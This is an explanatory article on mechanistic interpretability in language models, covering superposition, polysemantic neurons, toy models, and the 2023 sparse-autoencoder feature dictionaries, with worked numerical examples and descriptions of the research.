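# Monosemanticity, Feature Dictionaries and Steering Vectors in Language Models

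## Up to 2022: neurons, directions and superposition

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain what a neural network computes by studying the numbers inside it. Developers write the procedure that trains a language model, but training itself produces the rules the model follows and stores them in billions of numerical weights. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) describes the work as reverse engineering, in which researchers break the network into parts, propose what each part does, and test the proposal.

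Much of the difficulty has come from deciding how to break a network into parts. By 2022 many researchers had concluded that individual neurons, the obvious choice, were the wrong parts. Two families of tools followed. Feature dictionaries are large sets of internal patterns, found by a learning algorithm, each of which ideally stands for one concept. Steering vectors are lists of numbers that people add to a model's internal state to change its behaviour. Both rely on the idea that concepts correspond to directions in a space of many dimensions.

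### Activations, neurons and directions

Today's language models are mostly transformers, a type of neural network that splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts which token comes next. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) set out a way of describing them that later interpretability work largely adopted. The model turns each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers. That vector passes through a stack of layers, 96 of them in OpenAI's GPT-3. Each layer has an attention part and a feed-forward part, usually called the MLP. Attention moves information between token positions, while the MLP works on each position separately. Each part computes something from the vector and adds the result to it instead of overwriting it, so at any depth the vector is the sum of the original token vector and everything added so far.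 This running sum is called the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts the sum into a score for every token in its vocabulary.

An activation is the list of numbers that the model holds at one layer while it processes one token. In the residual stream, the list may have a few hundred entries in a small model and tens of thousands in a large one. Inside an MLP, it is typically four times as long, and each entry belongs to one neuron. A neuron takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the residual stream and passes it through a simple function such as ReLU, which keeps positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The result sets how much of a fixed vector the MLP adds back to the stream. Elhage and colleagues calculate that halfway through a 50-layer model, the neurons that have already written to the stream outnumber its dimensions by about 100 to 1, and about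 as many neurons have yet to read from it.

A list of numbers is also an arrow in a space with one axis per number, and a direction is a fixed arrow in that space. The dot product measures how strongly a direction is present in an activation. It is the sum of the products of their matching entries. For the activation (3, 1) and the direction (0.6, 0.8), which has length one, the dot product is 3 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2.6. If two directions are at right angles, their dot product is zero, and changing an activation along one doesn't affect its dot product with the other. A neuron is a direction that runs along a single axis. The first neuron here is the direction (1, 0), and its dot product with the activation is 3.

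No axis is special in the residual stream. Rotating the whole space, and every weight matrix that touches it to match, would leave the model's behavior unchanged. This doesn't work in an MLP, because ReLU acts on each entry separately and a rotation would change which values it sets to zero. Researchers therefore say that the MLP has a privileged basis, which is a reason to hope that single neurons are meaningful but doesn't guarantee it.

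### What counts as one feature

The idea that concepts lie along directions is older than the transformer. In the word vectors of earlier language software, subtracting the vector for "man" from the one for "king" and adding "woman" gives roughly the vector for "queen". *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) generalises from such results, while noting that the word-vector arithmetic has its critics. In its account, if features 1, 2, … are present with strengths x₁, x₂, … and have directions W₁, W₂, …, the activation is x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ + …. The features may depend on the text in complicated ways, but the step from strengths to activation has to be this simple. The paper's main argument for expecting this is that a neuron in the next layer starts by taking a weighted sum, which is a dot product, so it can pick up any feature stored as a direction in one step, while a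 feature stored in a more tangled way would need extra layers.

Some concepts are known exceptions because they form shapes that a single direction captures only in part. *The World Inside Neural Networks*, a 2026 overview from the interpretability company Goodfire, gathers studies in which the days of the week and the months of the year lie on closed loops inside models, and historical years lie along a smooth curve.

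"Feature" is hard to define exactly. If any function of the input counts, then "cat plus car" is as much a feature as "cat", which seems wrong. If only properties that people understand count, the term excludes any chemical properties that a protein-folding model may represent but chemists have not yet discovered. Elhage and colleagues lean towards defining a feature as a property that a sufficiently large network would reliably represent with a dedicated neuron. They admit that this is slightly circular and advise against settling on any definition too early. To follow the experiments, it is enough to think of a feature as a property of the input that the model represents internally, often along one direction.

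A unit is monosemantic if it responds to only one concept, and polysemantic if it responds to several that seem unrelated. Which label fits depends on what the observer counts as one concept. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes a neuron in an image-recognition network that fires for dog heads facing either way. Earlier layers detect left-facing and right-facing heads along separate pathways that inhibit each other, and the network then merges them. Most people would still call "dog head" one concept. A comment on *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, an essay on the AI safety site Alignment Forum, gives an opposite example, in which a researcher who knows little thermodynamics studies a direction that tracks entropy. The direction rises both when a system gets warmer and when two separate gases mix. The researcher dismisses it as polysemantic, although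 a physicist would see one quantity. Monosemanticity is thus a matter of degree, and any count of polysemantic neurons depends partly on which concepts the people counting recognize.

### Why researchers gave up on single neurons

The early hope came from neuroscience, where the "neuron doctrine" is the view that the single neuron is the basic unit of the nervous system. Sharkey and colleagues trace how researchers studying artificial networks adopted this assumption. They note that Geoffrey Hinton had already given theoretical reasons in 1981 to doubt that representations line up with individual neurons.

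In 2020 Olah and colleagues were still fairly optimistic. After thousands of hours studying the neurons of InceptionV1, a network that classifies photographs, they concluded that the typical neuron, or in some cases another direction, is understandable. They offered seven lines of evidence that certain neurons detect curves. When they optimised an image to make such a neuron fire, they got curves. When they rotated a photograph, the neuron gradually stopped firing and the neuron for the next orientation started. They also set the weights by hand, following their account of the mechanism, and got similar behaviour.

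Neuron 4e:55, one of the exceptions, responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Olah and colleagues looked for a subtle property that cats and cars share and found none. The images that activated the neuron most strongly contained whiskers and eyes, furry legs, or shiny car fronts as separate motifs. Such neurons interfere with the next stage of the analysis, in which researchers infer an algorithm from the weights between neurons. If a neuron with five meanings connects to another neuron with five meanings, one weight stands for 25 possible relations, which researchers can't consider individually.

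An example from the same network suggests how such mixtures arise. One middle layer contains a clean car detector, which responds to wheels at the bottom of its input region and car windows at the top. The next layer has no equally clean car detector and instead spreads "car" over several neurons that mostly detect dogs. Because the network already had a clean car detector, the mixing is unlikely to be an accident of overlapping visual features. Dogs and cars seldom appear in the same place, so later layers can usually still tell them apart, and the network needs fewer neurons.

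Neurons in language models looked harder to interpret. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) studied a very small model with one layer and 512 MLP neurons. One of its neurons fires on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (the messages a browser sends to ask for a web page) and Korean text. Larger models gave similar results. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* cites an attempt to have GPT-4 write short explanations for some 307,000 neurons in the older model GPT-2. Only 5,203 of the explanations, fewer than 2 percent, accounted for more than half of the variation in a neuron's activity. A low score may reflect a poor explanation as well as a confusing neuron, so the figure is a weak estimate of how many neurons are polysemantic. The result still discouraged most of the field from focusing on neurons, a decision that some researchers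 reconsidered in 2026.

### The superposition hypothesis

Superposition is a hypothesis that would explain the observed polysemanticity of neurons. According to the hypothesis, a network stores more features than it has neurons by giving them overlapping directions. An n-dimensional space can hold only n mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular directions it can hold grows exponentially with n. Because the directions overlap, activating one feature also slightly changes the readings of its near neighbours, an effect called interference. This interference is tolerable if features are sparse, meaning that each is absent from most inputs, because few of them are then active at once.

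For some years, the idea of superposition was popular mainly because it was appealing. In *Softmax Linear Units*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) acknowledged that there was little evidence for it and provided some. They replaced the usual function inside each neuron with one that lets large values suppress small ones. A vector such as (4, 1, 4, 1) becomes roughly (2, 0, 2, 0), while (1, 1, 1, 1) shrinks to a quarter of its size, so a feature spread thinly over many neurons loses strength. In blinded tests, people could quickly find a hypothesis for 60 percent of the neurons, against 35 percent in ordinary models. This is a much easier standard than the one for GPT-2, since a quick hypothesis need not predict half of the variation. But the change made the models perform like ordinary ones 30 to 50 percent smaller, as one would expect if superposition is useful to a network and the change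 suppressed it. An additional step that rescales the activations restored the lost performance, apparently because it let the thinly spread features back in at low amplitude. Parts of the models therefore became easier to interpret, but other parts may have become harder.

### A toy model with known features

A more direct demonstration followed three months later, in September 2022. In a real model nobody has a list of the true features to check against. Elhage and colleagues avoided the problem in their toy-model paper by inventing the features themselves. Each input x is a list of n feature strengths. Every strength is zero with probability S, the sparsity, and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. A matrix W squeezes this list into a shorter activation h = Wx with only m entries, and column i of W is the direction that feature i receives. The network then tries to rebuild its input:

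x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Multiplying by Wᵀ takes the dot product of h with every feature's direction. The bias b adds a constant to each result, and ReLU sets negative values to zero. Training minimises the squared difference between x and x′, with each feature's squared error multiplied by an importance I. The importances reflect that some features help with a task far more than others. For example, a floppy-ear detector is more useful than most features in a network that distinguishes dog breeds.

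Without the ReLU, superposition never pays. The network keeps the m most important features, gives each its own perpendicular direction and drops the rest. The loss for this linear version shows why. Up to constants, it is

Σᵢ Iᵢ(1 − ‖Wᵢ‖²)² + Σᵢ≠ⱼ Iⱼ(Wⱼ·Wᵢ)²

The left-hand sum falls as features receive directions of full length. The right-hand sum is the interference, which rises when directions overlap. The ReLU changes this balance by removing some of the interference. When only one feature is active, the ReLU sets negative dot products with other features to zero, so they add no error. A negative bias can push small positive dot products below zero as well.

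The smallest case has two features and one dimension. The network can represent one feature and ignore the other, or it can represent both by using the directions 1 and −1, so that a positive activation means one feature and a negative activation the other. The second solution fails only when both features are active, because they cancel. Elhage and colleagues varied the sparsity and made one feature between a tenth and ten times as important as the other. They found sharp boundaries between these solutions. A feature goes from absent to superposed, or from superposed to having its own dimension, in something like a phase change.

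With five features of differing importance in two dimensions, the network's arrangement again changed in distinct steps as sparsity increased. When the features were always present, the network stored the two most important at right angles and ignored the other three. At 80 percent sparsity, it stored four features as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90 percent, it stored all five, with their directions forming a pentagon.

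Let the pentagon's five directions have length one and lie 72 degrees apart. The dot product of two directions is cos 72° ≈ 0.31 if they are neighbours and cos 144° ≈ −0.81 if they are not. A bias of −0.31 is just enough to cancel the overlap between neighbours. The table gives the rebuilt strength of every feature when the active ones have strength 1.

| Feature read back | Only 1 active | 1 and 3 active | 1 and 2 active |
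|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.69 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.31 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When only feature 1 is active, its reading is 1 − 0.31 = 0.69 and all the others are zero. The reading is too low, but it is for the right feature. When features 1 and 3 are active together, each lowers the other's reading by 0.81. This leaves 1 − 0.81 − 0.31, which is negative, so both readings become zero. Feature 2 lies between them and receives 0.31 from each. After the bias subtracts 0.31, its reading is 0.31, even though feature 2 is inactive.

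Trained networks lengthen the directions to compensate for the weak reading. With a squared length of about 1.45 and a bias of −0.45, the network reconstructs a single active feature of strength 1 as 1. Features 1 and 3 still interfere with each other, and the false reading for feature 2 grows to 0.45.

How well the features are recovered therefore depends on how often they coincide. If each of the five is present half of the time, 81 percent of inputs contain two or more. If each is present a tenth of the time, about 8 percent do. Recovery also depends on which features coincide. As the last column of the table shows, two neighbours that are active together are recovered almost perfectly, because each one's overlap with the other cancels the bias. This fits what Elhage and colleagues found in the same study. When they made certain features always appear together, the network tended to place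 them at right angles, or side by side where it had no room for that. When features never appeared together, it tended to place them in opposite directions, where the ReLU removes the interference.

The activation h in this version passes through no ReLU, so it has no neurons in the strict sense. When Elhage and colleagues added a ReLU there, in a network with ten features and five neurons, polysemantic neurons appeared as features became rarer. Every neuron represented a single feature when features were present at least half of the time, and several features when they were present less than about 8 percent of the time. Between these frequencies, the layer contained both kinds of neuron, as layers in real networks do.

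A further experiment tested whether a network can compute with superposed features or only store them. The network had to output the absolute value of each of 100 features using 40 neurons. An exact solution needs two neurons per feature, one for positive values and one for negative, so 40 neurons are enough for only 20 features. When the features were sparse, the trained networks approximated the absolute values of more than 20, with each neuron contributing to several of the calculations.

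### How much fits, and how far the toy model carries over

A closely related problem in mathematics is compressed sensing, which means recovering a long list of numbers from a few measurements when most of the numbers are zero. If at most k of the n entries are non-zero, the number of measurements needed grows at least in proportion to k log(n/k). The toy network recovers features with only a single multiplication and a ReLU, which is far less powerful than the algorithms in that field, so their limits apply to it too. Elhage and colleagues use this to bound the amount of superposition. When each feature is present with a fixed probability p, the number of dimensions required grows at least in proportion to −n p log p. For a fixed p, the number of features can therefore grow at most linearly with the number of dimensions, although the geometry alone might suggest exponential growth. The bound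 is lower for rarer features, falling by a factor of five if p drops from one in ten to one in a hundred.

Three outside groups, at Redwood Research, DeepMind and OpenAI, reproduced core results of the paper before it was published. The Redwood group also reported that the boundaries between the phases look quite different when ReLU is replaced with other functions. These replications make it very likely that the toy model behaves as described, but they reveal little about language models, for which the evidence was circumstantial. Real layers contain both clean and mixed neurons. In InceptionV1, the share of mixed neurons grows with depth, as the toy model would predict, because features in deeper layers are more specific and presumably rarer. Elhage and colleagues expected superposition to carry over to real networks, but were much less sure that the pentagons and other shapes would.

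### Polysemantic neurons without superposition

A neuron can also respond to several features when the layer has enough neurons to give each feature its own. Suppose that two features in a two-neuron layer have the directions (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, −0.6). Both neurons contribute to both features and look polysemantic. But the directions are perpendicular, so a dot product with each recovers its feature exactly. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* lists this case and two others: features that the network does not store as directions, and something closer to rote memorisation, with no meaningful features to find. Its author also trained small networks that were wide enough to solve simple tasks perfectly with one neuron per job. They reached zero error but were still polysemantic, which suggests that the training process itself may contribute. The essay has no demonstration from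 a full-size model, and its author expects superposition to explain a substantial part of the polysemanticity that researchers see.

Whether a model stores more features than it has dimensions determines which tool can find them. If a model with 10,000 dimensions stores only ten features, some rotation of the space will line them up with the axes. No rotation can do this for a million features, so researchers need a list of directions much longer than the number of dimensions.

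Bricken and colleagues found that polysemanticity can also arise from the way language models learn. A simple example is a model with one neuron that is either on or off. The text contains four equally common features, A, B, C and D, which never occur together and are each followed by a different token. Training minimises the cross-entropy loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave the correct token, averaged over the text.

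If the neuron fires only for A, the model predicts perfectly in that quarter of cases. In the other three quarters, three tokens remain possible, so the average loss is ¾ ln 3 ≈ 0.82. If the neuron fires for both A and B, two tokens remain possible whether it is on or off, and the loss is ln 2 ≈ 0.69. Training therefore favours the polysemantic neuron, because halving the uncertainty in every case reduces the average loss more than removing it in a quarter of cases. The features never occur together, so they do not overlap or interfere. One could also call the neuron monosemantic and say it stands for "A or B", which again raises the question of what counts as one concept.

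Elhage and colleagues had named two main ways to deal with superposition: training models without it, or finding the overlapping directions in an ordinary model after training. Bricken and colleagues tried the first, in the extreme case by allowing only one neuron to be active at a time. That rules out superposition, but the neurons remained polysemantic, and the team abandoned the approach. They turned to sparse autoencoders, small networks that learn a long list of directions from an ordinary model's recorded activations. A sparse autoencoder trains on squared error, which does not give ambiguous units the same advantage that cross-entropy does.

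### Four claims that need different evidence

Suppose such a method returns a unit that researchers label "Korean text". They may then make several claims about it that are easy to confuse. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) distinguish four such claims in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies.

Recoverability means that the method has found real structure. Checking this directly requires knowing the true features in advance, as in the toy model, where the experimenters chose them. Semantic interpretability means that the label fits. A handful of Korean sentences on which the unit fires is weak evidence for the label "Korean", which should also predict how the unit responds to new text, including near misses such as Japanese. Mechanistic faithfulness means that the model uses the unit in its computation. To test this, researchers have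 to intervene, for example by switching the unit off, and show that the predicted change does not come from general damage or another pathway. Behavioural utility means that the unit helps with a task, such as detecting Korean or making the model write it. Researchers can test this by comparing the unit with simpler methods that had access to the same information.

Success on one of these does not imply success on the others. Lamsiyah and colleagues cite a 2024 example from Makelov and co-authors, in which editing a model's activations along one direction changed its answer as intended. That direction combined a component that tracked the concept but did not affect the output with another that could affect the output but was normally inactive. By connecting the two, the edit changed the answer through a route the model had not been using.

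## 2023: the first feature dictionaries, on small models

In autumn 2023, two groups published feature dictionaries for small language models within weeks of each other. Bricken and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic made theirs for the single layer of a model they had built for the purpose. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, studied two of the openly available Pythia models, which have 6 and 24 layers.

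Both groups had read Conjecture's *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*, an interim report by Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge. The three researchers made artificial activations from known directions, twice as many as there were dimensions, with only a few active at a time. A sparse autoencoder trained only on these activations learned directions close to the true ones. This somewhat surprised them, because a network could in principle reconstruct its input well from the wrong directions. The results on a small language model looked so different from those on the artificial data that the researchers could not tell whether the method had worked.

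### How a sparse autoencoder works

Researchers first run the language model over a large body of text and record the activation at one place in the network for each token they sample. The language model's weights stay fixed throughout, and nobody labels the text. Each recorded activation x then passes through a small separate network. Its encoder computes a list of strengths,

f = ReLU(W_e(x − b_d) + b_e)

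and its decoder rebuilds the activation from them:

x̂ = b_d + W_d f

The vector b_d is a learned constant, roughly a typical activation. The encoder subtracts it and the decoder adds it back, so the strengths only have to represent how x differs from it. Each row of W_e measures x along one direction, and b_e shifts the result up or down before the ReLU. The columns of W_d are the feature dictionary. Each column is a vector of length one, and the decoder multiplies each by its strength and adds the results. Both 2023 papers call the hidden units "features", but "latent" is a more cautious word, since a hidden unit may not match anything the model represents.

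A dictionary with more latents than dimensions could copy its input in countless ways. Training therefore minimises a loss with two parts, averaged over all the recorded activations:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + …)

The left term is the squared reconstruction error. The right term, the L1 penalty, is proportional to the total strength the encoder uses, and λ sets its weight. The directions must have length one because the autoencoder could otherwise double the length of every direction and halve every strength, which would halve the penalty without changing the reconstruction.

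Suppose a layer has two neurons, the dictionary contains the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), and all the constants are zero. The activation (1.2, 1.6) then has two perfect reconstructions. The latents for (1, 0) and (0, 1) can rebuild it with strengths 1.2 and 1.6, at a penalty of 2.8λ. The latent for (0.6, 0.8) can rebuild it alone with strength 2, at a penalty of 2λ. Both reconstructions have zero squared error, so training favours the single latent because its penalty is lower.

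The encoder has to reach that answer in one step. If it took the dot product with each dictionary direction, the three latents would be 1.2, 1.6 and 2, and the decoder would rebuild (2.4, 3.2), which is twice too large. The encoder can avoid this by measuring along a slightly different direction from the one the decoder adds back. With the encoder row (1, −0.75), the latent for (1, 0) is 1.2 − 0.75 × 1.6 = 0 on this activation, but it is still 1 on the activation (1, 0). Bricken and colleagues learned W_e and W_d separately for this reason. They found that latents with similar dictionary directions had encoder rows that pointed further apart. Cunningham and colleagues used the same weights for both, because they thought the direction that detects a feature should also define it.

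The penalty also makes latents read too low. If λ is 0.2, the perfect reconstruction with strength 2 has a loss of 0.4, all from the penalty. Lowering the strength to 1.9 adds an error of 0.01 but cuts the penalty to 0.38, for a total of 0.39. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) attributes it in part to this shrinkage that dictionaries recovered less of a layer's function than the team had hoped.

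Bricken and colleagues tried several dictionary-learning algorithms more powerful than the autoencoder. They chose the autoencoder because it can handle billions of examples and computes in much the same way as an MLP layer. An algorithm that searches at length for the best combination of directions might find structure that the language model itself cannot access.

### Latents that never fire

A latent is dead when its ReLU outputs zero for every input. Small changes to its encoder weights then do not affect the loss, so training cannot revive it. The penalty makes dead latents common because it pushes down all strengths, including those of latents whose directions are not yet useful.

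Bricken and colleagues reset dead latents, those that had not fired in the previous 12,500 steps, four times during the first 100,000 of a million training steps. Each time, they measured the autoencoder's loss on 819,200 recorded activations. For each dead latent, they drew one of these activations with probability proportional to the square of its loss, which favored activations the autoencoder reconstructed poorly. They scaled the drawn activation to length one and made it the latent's new dictionary direction. They set the latent's encoder row to the same direction, at a fifth of the average length of the rows for latents that still fired, so that the reset latent would fire only weakly and hardly disturb the others.

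The resets helped but did not solve the problem. In the dictionary the team studied most closely, 168 of 4,096 latents never fired on 100 million tokens, and another 292 fired on fewer than one token in a million. The team left both groups out of its later analyses. Anthropic reported in its 2024 update that most latents in very wide dictionaries ended up in the second group, and suggested that the penalty had suppressed them before they became useful.

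### The Arabic-script latent

The one-layer model in the Anthropic study has 512 MLP neurons and a residual stream of 128 dimensions. Robert Huben, a co-author of the Pythia paper, estimates in *Comparing Anthropic's Dictionary Learning to Ours* (2023) that it has only about 200,000 weights outside the tables that convert between tokens and vectors. Bricken and colleagues chose a single layer partly because a latent's effect on the output is then nearly linear and so easy to calculate. They trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents on about 8 billion MLP activations, and mostly studied the one with 4,096 latents, or eight for every neuron.

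One of its latents responds to Arabic script, which Arabic, Farsi and Urdu share. To test this latent on millions of tokens, the team automatically scored each piece of text by how much more likely it was to occur in Arabic script than in the data as a whole. This ratio is easy to estimate because Arabic characters have their own range of codes.

Arabic script makes up 0.13 percent of the training tokens but 81 percent of the tokens that activate the latent. This share rises with activation strength, from 25 percent when the latent is barely active to 98 percent when its value is above 5. Strong activations affect the output more, so the weak activations on other text matter less, though they may mean that the learned direction is slightly off.

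The latent should also fire whenever Arabic is present. Its activity has a high but imperfect correlation of 0.74 with the automatic score over 40 million tokens. In a random sample, it missed the Arabic definite article, the prefix "al-", five times, and another latent for Arabic script fired each time. The model also splits many Arabic characters into two tokens, and this latent fires only on the second, while a different latent fires on the first. This dictionary therefore represents Arabic script with a small group of latents.

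A latent could pass all of these tests by tracking a pattern in the text that the model never uses. Effects on the model's output are better evidence, because the autoencoder isn't trained on that output. The tokens that this latent makes most likely are Arabic characters and fragments of them. When Bricken and colleagues ablated the latent, subtracting its contribution from the activation before the rest of the model ran, the model became worse at predicting Arabic text. They also clamped the latent, holding it at its highest observed value, and gave the model the numbers from 1 to 10. The model wrote Arabic instead of continuing the sequence as it normally would.

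They also checked that the Arabic latent had not just copied a single neuron. Among the 20 strongest examples for each of the 512 neurons, they found only one piece of Arabic text, so anyone inspecting the neurons one by one would have missed the latent. The neuron whose activity best matches it responds to a mixture of non-English languages, and at least 27 neurons contribute noticeably to the latent's direction.

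The authors concede that they picked this latent, along with three others for DNA sequences, Hebrew and base64, because the contexts are easy to define by computer. (Base64 is a way of writing arbitrary data as letters and digits.) The other three latents' activations correlated with the automatic scores at 0.8 for DNA, 0.55 for Hebrew and 0.38 for base64. A low correlation can result from flaws in the automatic score. The base64 score also rises on hexadecimal strings, for which the dictionary has a separate latent, and the DNA score misses sequences containing spaces, which the DNA latent activates on.

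### How readable the typical latent is

For a less selective sample, Adam Jermyn, one of the paper's authors, rated 162 latents and neurons without knowing which were which. He saw examples from the whole range of activation, because many polysemantic neurons appear to have a single meaning in the examples that activate them most strongly. He scored each one out of 14, based on his confidence in an interpretation, how specific it was, and how well it fitted both the examples and the effects on the output. The median latent scored 12, while the median neuron scored 0, which means that Jermyn could not form a hypothesis about it. A single rater from the team is weak evidence, but the gap is too wide for ordinary differences of judgement to explain.

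To cover more latents, the team had Anthropic's model Claude write an explanation of each one from examples. In a new session, Claude used that explanation to predict the latent's activations on text it hadn't seen. Its predictions were markedly better for latents than for neurons. Claude also used the explanations to judge whether a latent or neuron makes a given token more likely. It was right 74 percent of the time on average for latents and 58 percent for neurons, compared with 50 percent for random guessing.

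A control experiment showed that the automated scores can mislead. The team shuffled the entries in every weight matrix of the model, which destroyed whatever it had learned, and trained a new dictionary on the result. When Claude predicted activations, the median score was higher for the shuffled model's latents than for the real model's. Many of the shuffled model's latents fire on a single token wherever it occurs, so they are easy to explain correctly. Among the rest, the real model's latents scored higher. The real model's latents also did better in the human ratings and when Claude guessed their effects on the output, both of which depend on what the model does with a latent. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (2025) later found similar automated scores for random and trained models and recommended making this control routine.

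### How much of the layer the dictionary captures

Readable latents might still leave out most of what a layer does. To estimate how much, Bricken and colleagues replaced the MLP's activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction and measured how well the model still predicted text. The share of the layer's benefit that the dictionary recovers is

(loss with the MLP set to zero − loss with the reconstruction) ÷ (loss with the MLP set to zero − original loss)

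This came to 79 percent for the dictionary of 4,096 latents and 94.5 percent for a dictionary of 131,072 with a weak penalty. The authors think the measure makes their dictionaries look better than they are, because a model with its MLP set to zero is an easy baseline to beat. They reached similarly high percentages by training a transformer with a small MLP from scratch. They also expect the last few percent to contain a long tail of rare features. The reconstruction uses every latent, whether or not anyone can interpret it, so the 79 percent doesn't measure how much of the layer people understood.

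### Feature splitting

Bricken and colleagues unexpectedly found that a single latent in a small dictionary can correspond to several in a larger one, which they called feature splitting. For example, one latent fires on base64 text in a dictionary of 512 latents, three do in a dictionary of 4,096, and many more do in a dictionary of 16,384.

Two of the three base64 latents in the middle-sized dictionary were easy to tell apart, since one prefers letters and the other digits. The digit latent does not predict another digit next, because the tokeniser would have merged two adjacent digits into one token. The third latent seemed to fire without any rule until the researchers decoded the strings that activated it most and found ordinary readable text. A method that only tests for known concepts would have missed this distinction, because nobody had thought to look for it.

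Latents for common words also split. One of the larger dictionaries has more than a hundred latents that respond mainly to "the" in different contexts. A coarse latent for "the" in mathematical prose raises the probability of words such as "denominator" and "remainder", while a finer one for machine learning raises that of "dataset" and "classifier". Latents sometimes merge as well as split when the dictionary grows, so they don't form a strict tree.

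Bricken and colleagues took a fairly positive view of this splitting. Related latents point in similar directions, so a small dictionary may summarize a large one, and the exact number of latents may matter little. But the penalty could also explain the splitting. In the worked example, one latent for (0.6, 0.8) incurred a smaller penalty than two latents for (1, 0) and (0, 1). If (1, 0) stood for "the" and (0, 1) for physics, the penalty would likewise favor a latent for "the in physics text", even if the model stores the word and the subject separately. Bricken and colleagues acknowledge that the penalty may favor such combinations too strongly, but they expect the model itself to use some of them, since a combination allows sharper predictions than adding up "words that follow the" and "words common in physics". Later critics treated splitting as a reason to doubt that dictionaries find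 a model's own units.

The best evidence that the latents were not just products of a single run of the algorithm came from a second model with the same design and training text but different random starting weights. The team matched each latent in the first model's dictionary with the latent in the second's whose activity correlated most strongly with it. The correlation was 0.91 for the Arabic latent, and the median over all latents was 0.72, compared with 0.46 when the team matched neurons the same way. As the team says, two near-identical models are the easiest possible test. A shared quirk of the method could also produce some of the agreement.

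### Dictionaries for the Pythia models

Cunningham and colleagues used ordinary models with several layers and studied a different part of the network. This partly answers the possible objection that a one-layer model is too simple to learn much from.

| | Anthropic's model | Pythia models |
|---|---|---|
| Layers | 1 | 6 and 24 |
| Part studied | MLP neurons | Mainly the residual stream |
| Numbers in an activation | 512 | 512 and 1,024 |
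| Activations used for training | 8 billion | 5 to 50 million |
| Encoder and decoder | Separate weights | Same weights |
| Dead latents | Reset four times | Not reset |

They scored latents with an OpenAI method similar to the one Bricken and colleagues used. They gave GPT-4 five text fragments that strongly activated a latent and had it write an explanation. GPT-3.5 then used the explanation to predict the latent's activity on five other strongly activating fragments and five random ones. The score is the correlation between the latent's predicted and actual activity.

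The group compared 150 latents per layer with equal numbers of directions from four simpler methods: single axes of the residual stream, random directions, principal component analysis (which finds perpendicular directions along which the data vary most) and independent component analysis (which finds directions along which the distribution of values least resembles a bell curve). In the early layers of the six-layer model, the latents scored far higher than all four. By the fifth layer they were about level with independent component analysis, and in the last layer they had almost no advantage. The authors suggest that latents in late layers may be easier to explain by their effect on the output, which GPT-4 did not see. The single axes did no better than random directions, as expected if no axis of the residual stream is special.

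Although the latents were more interpretable, some were still hard to interpret. The first five latents in one dictionary scored 0.33, −0.11, 0.55, 0.57 and 0.19. The second latent's negative score means that GPT-4's description of it, "actions performed by a subject or object", predicted its activations worse than chance.

The causal test used sentences such as "Then, Alice and Bob went to the store. Alice gave a snack to", which the model should complete with "Bob". The researchers also ran the model on a version with "Vanessa" in place of "Bob" and recorded the strengths of all latents at one layer. They then went back to the original sentence and changed chosen latents to their values from the Vanessa version. If cⱼ is a latent's strength on the original sentence, c′ⱼ its strength on the other, and dⱼ its direction, the edited activation is

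x + Σⱼ (c′ⱼ − cⱼ)dⱼ

where the sum covers only the chosen latents. A search procedure ranked the latents by how much each brought the model's predictions closer to those for the Vanessa sentence. In the 24-layer model, Cunningham and colleagues came equally close with fewer and smaller changes than when they edited principal components. A dictionary trained without the penalty did not have this advantage, so sparsity seems to have been what helped.

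Sparser dictionaries left the predictions further from the target, even after many edits, because the formula changes only what the dictionary describes. Any information about the name in the reconstruction error stays as it was. The test also covers only one well-studied task. It shows that editing latents can change an answer efficiently, but not that the model computes the answer with them.

Case studies of individual latents gave results similar to those of the Arabic case study. One latent fires almost only on apostrophes, and removing it mainly lowers the score of the token "s", as in "let's". Separate latents cover the apostrophes in "I'll" and "don't", which looks like the splitting that Bricken and colleagues described.

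The Pythia dictionaries lost considerable information. When the group replaced the activations at one layer of the smaller model with the dictionary's reconstructions, perplexity rose from 25 to 40. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing among, so the model became much less certain. The method also worked poorly on MLP layers. In some dictionaries with twice as many latents as neurons, more than half of the latents were dead or activated too little to score, which left fewer usable latents than neurons. Anthropic had more success on MLP layers, possibly because it trained for longer and used resets, but the studies differ in too many ways to be sure.

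### No measure of a good dictionary

Bricken and colleagues spent a long time looking for a single number that would show whether a change had improved a dictionary, as held-out loss usually does in machine learning, but found none. They hoped the best dictionary would be the one that gave the shortest combined description of the data and the autoencoder. But dictionaries with hundreds of latents active at a time could score best on that measure, and those were harder to interpret. The team relied instead on whether latents made sense on inspection, how often they fired, how large the reconstruction error was, and whether the method worked on toy data with known answers. They described themselves as "wandering in the dark" to some extent.

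Each of the obvious measures of a dictionary's quality had failed in at least one test. In Conjecture's experiments on artificial data, a weak penalty gave a low reconstruction error but the wrong directions. Automated scores were higher for a model with shuffled weights than for the original. In early 2024, Anthropic avoided shrinkage by trying a penalty that stops increasing with a latent's strength once the latent is clearly active. The new dictionaries recovered more of the loss with fewer active latents, often by a wide margin, but people found their latents much harder to interpret. In 2026, Lamsiyah and colleagues still advised researchers to report reconstruction, recovery of known structure and preserved behaviour separately.

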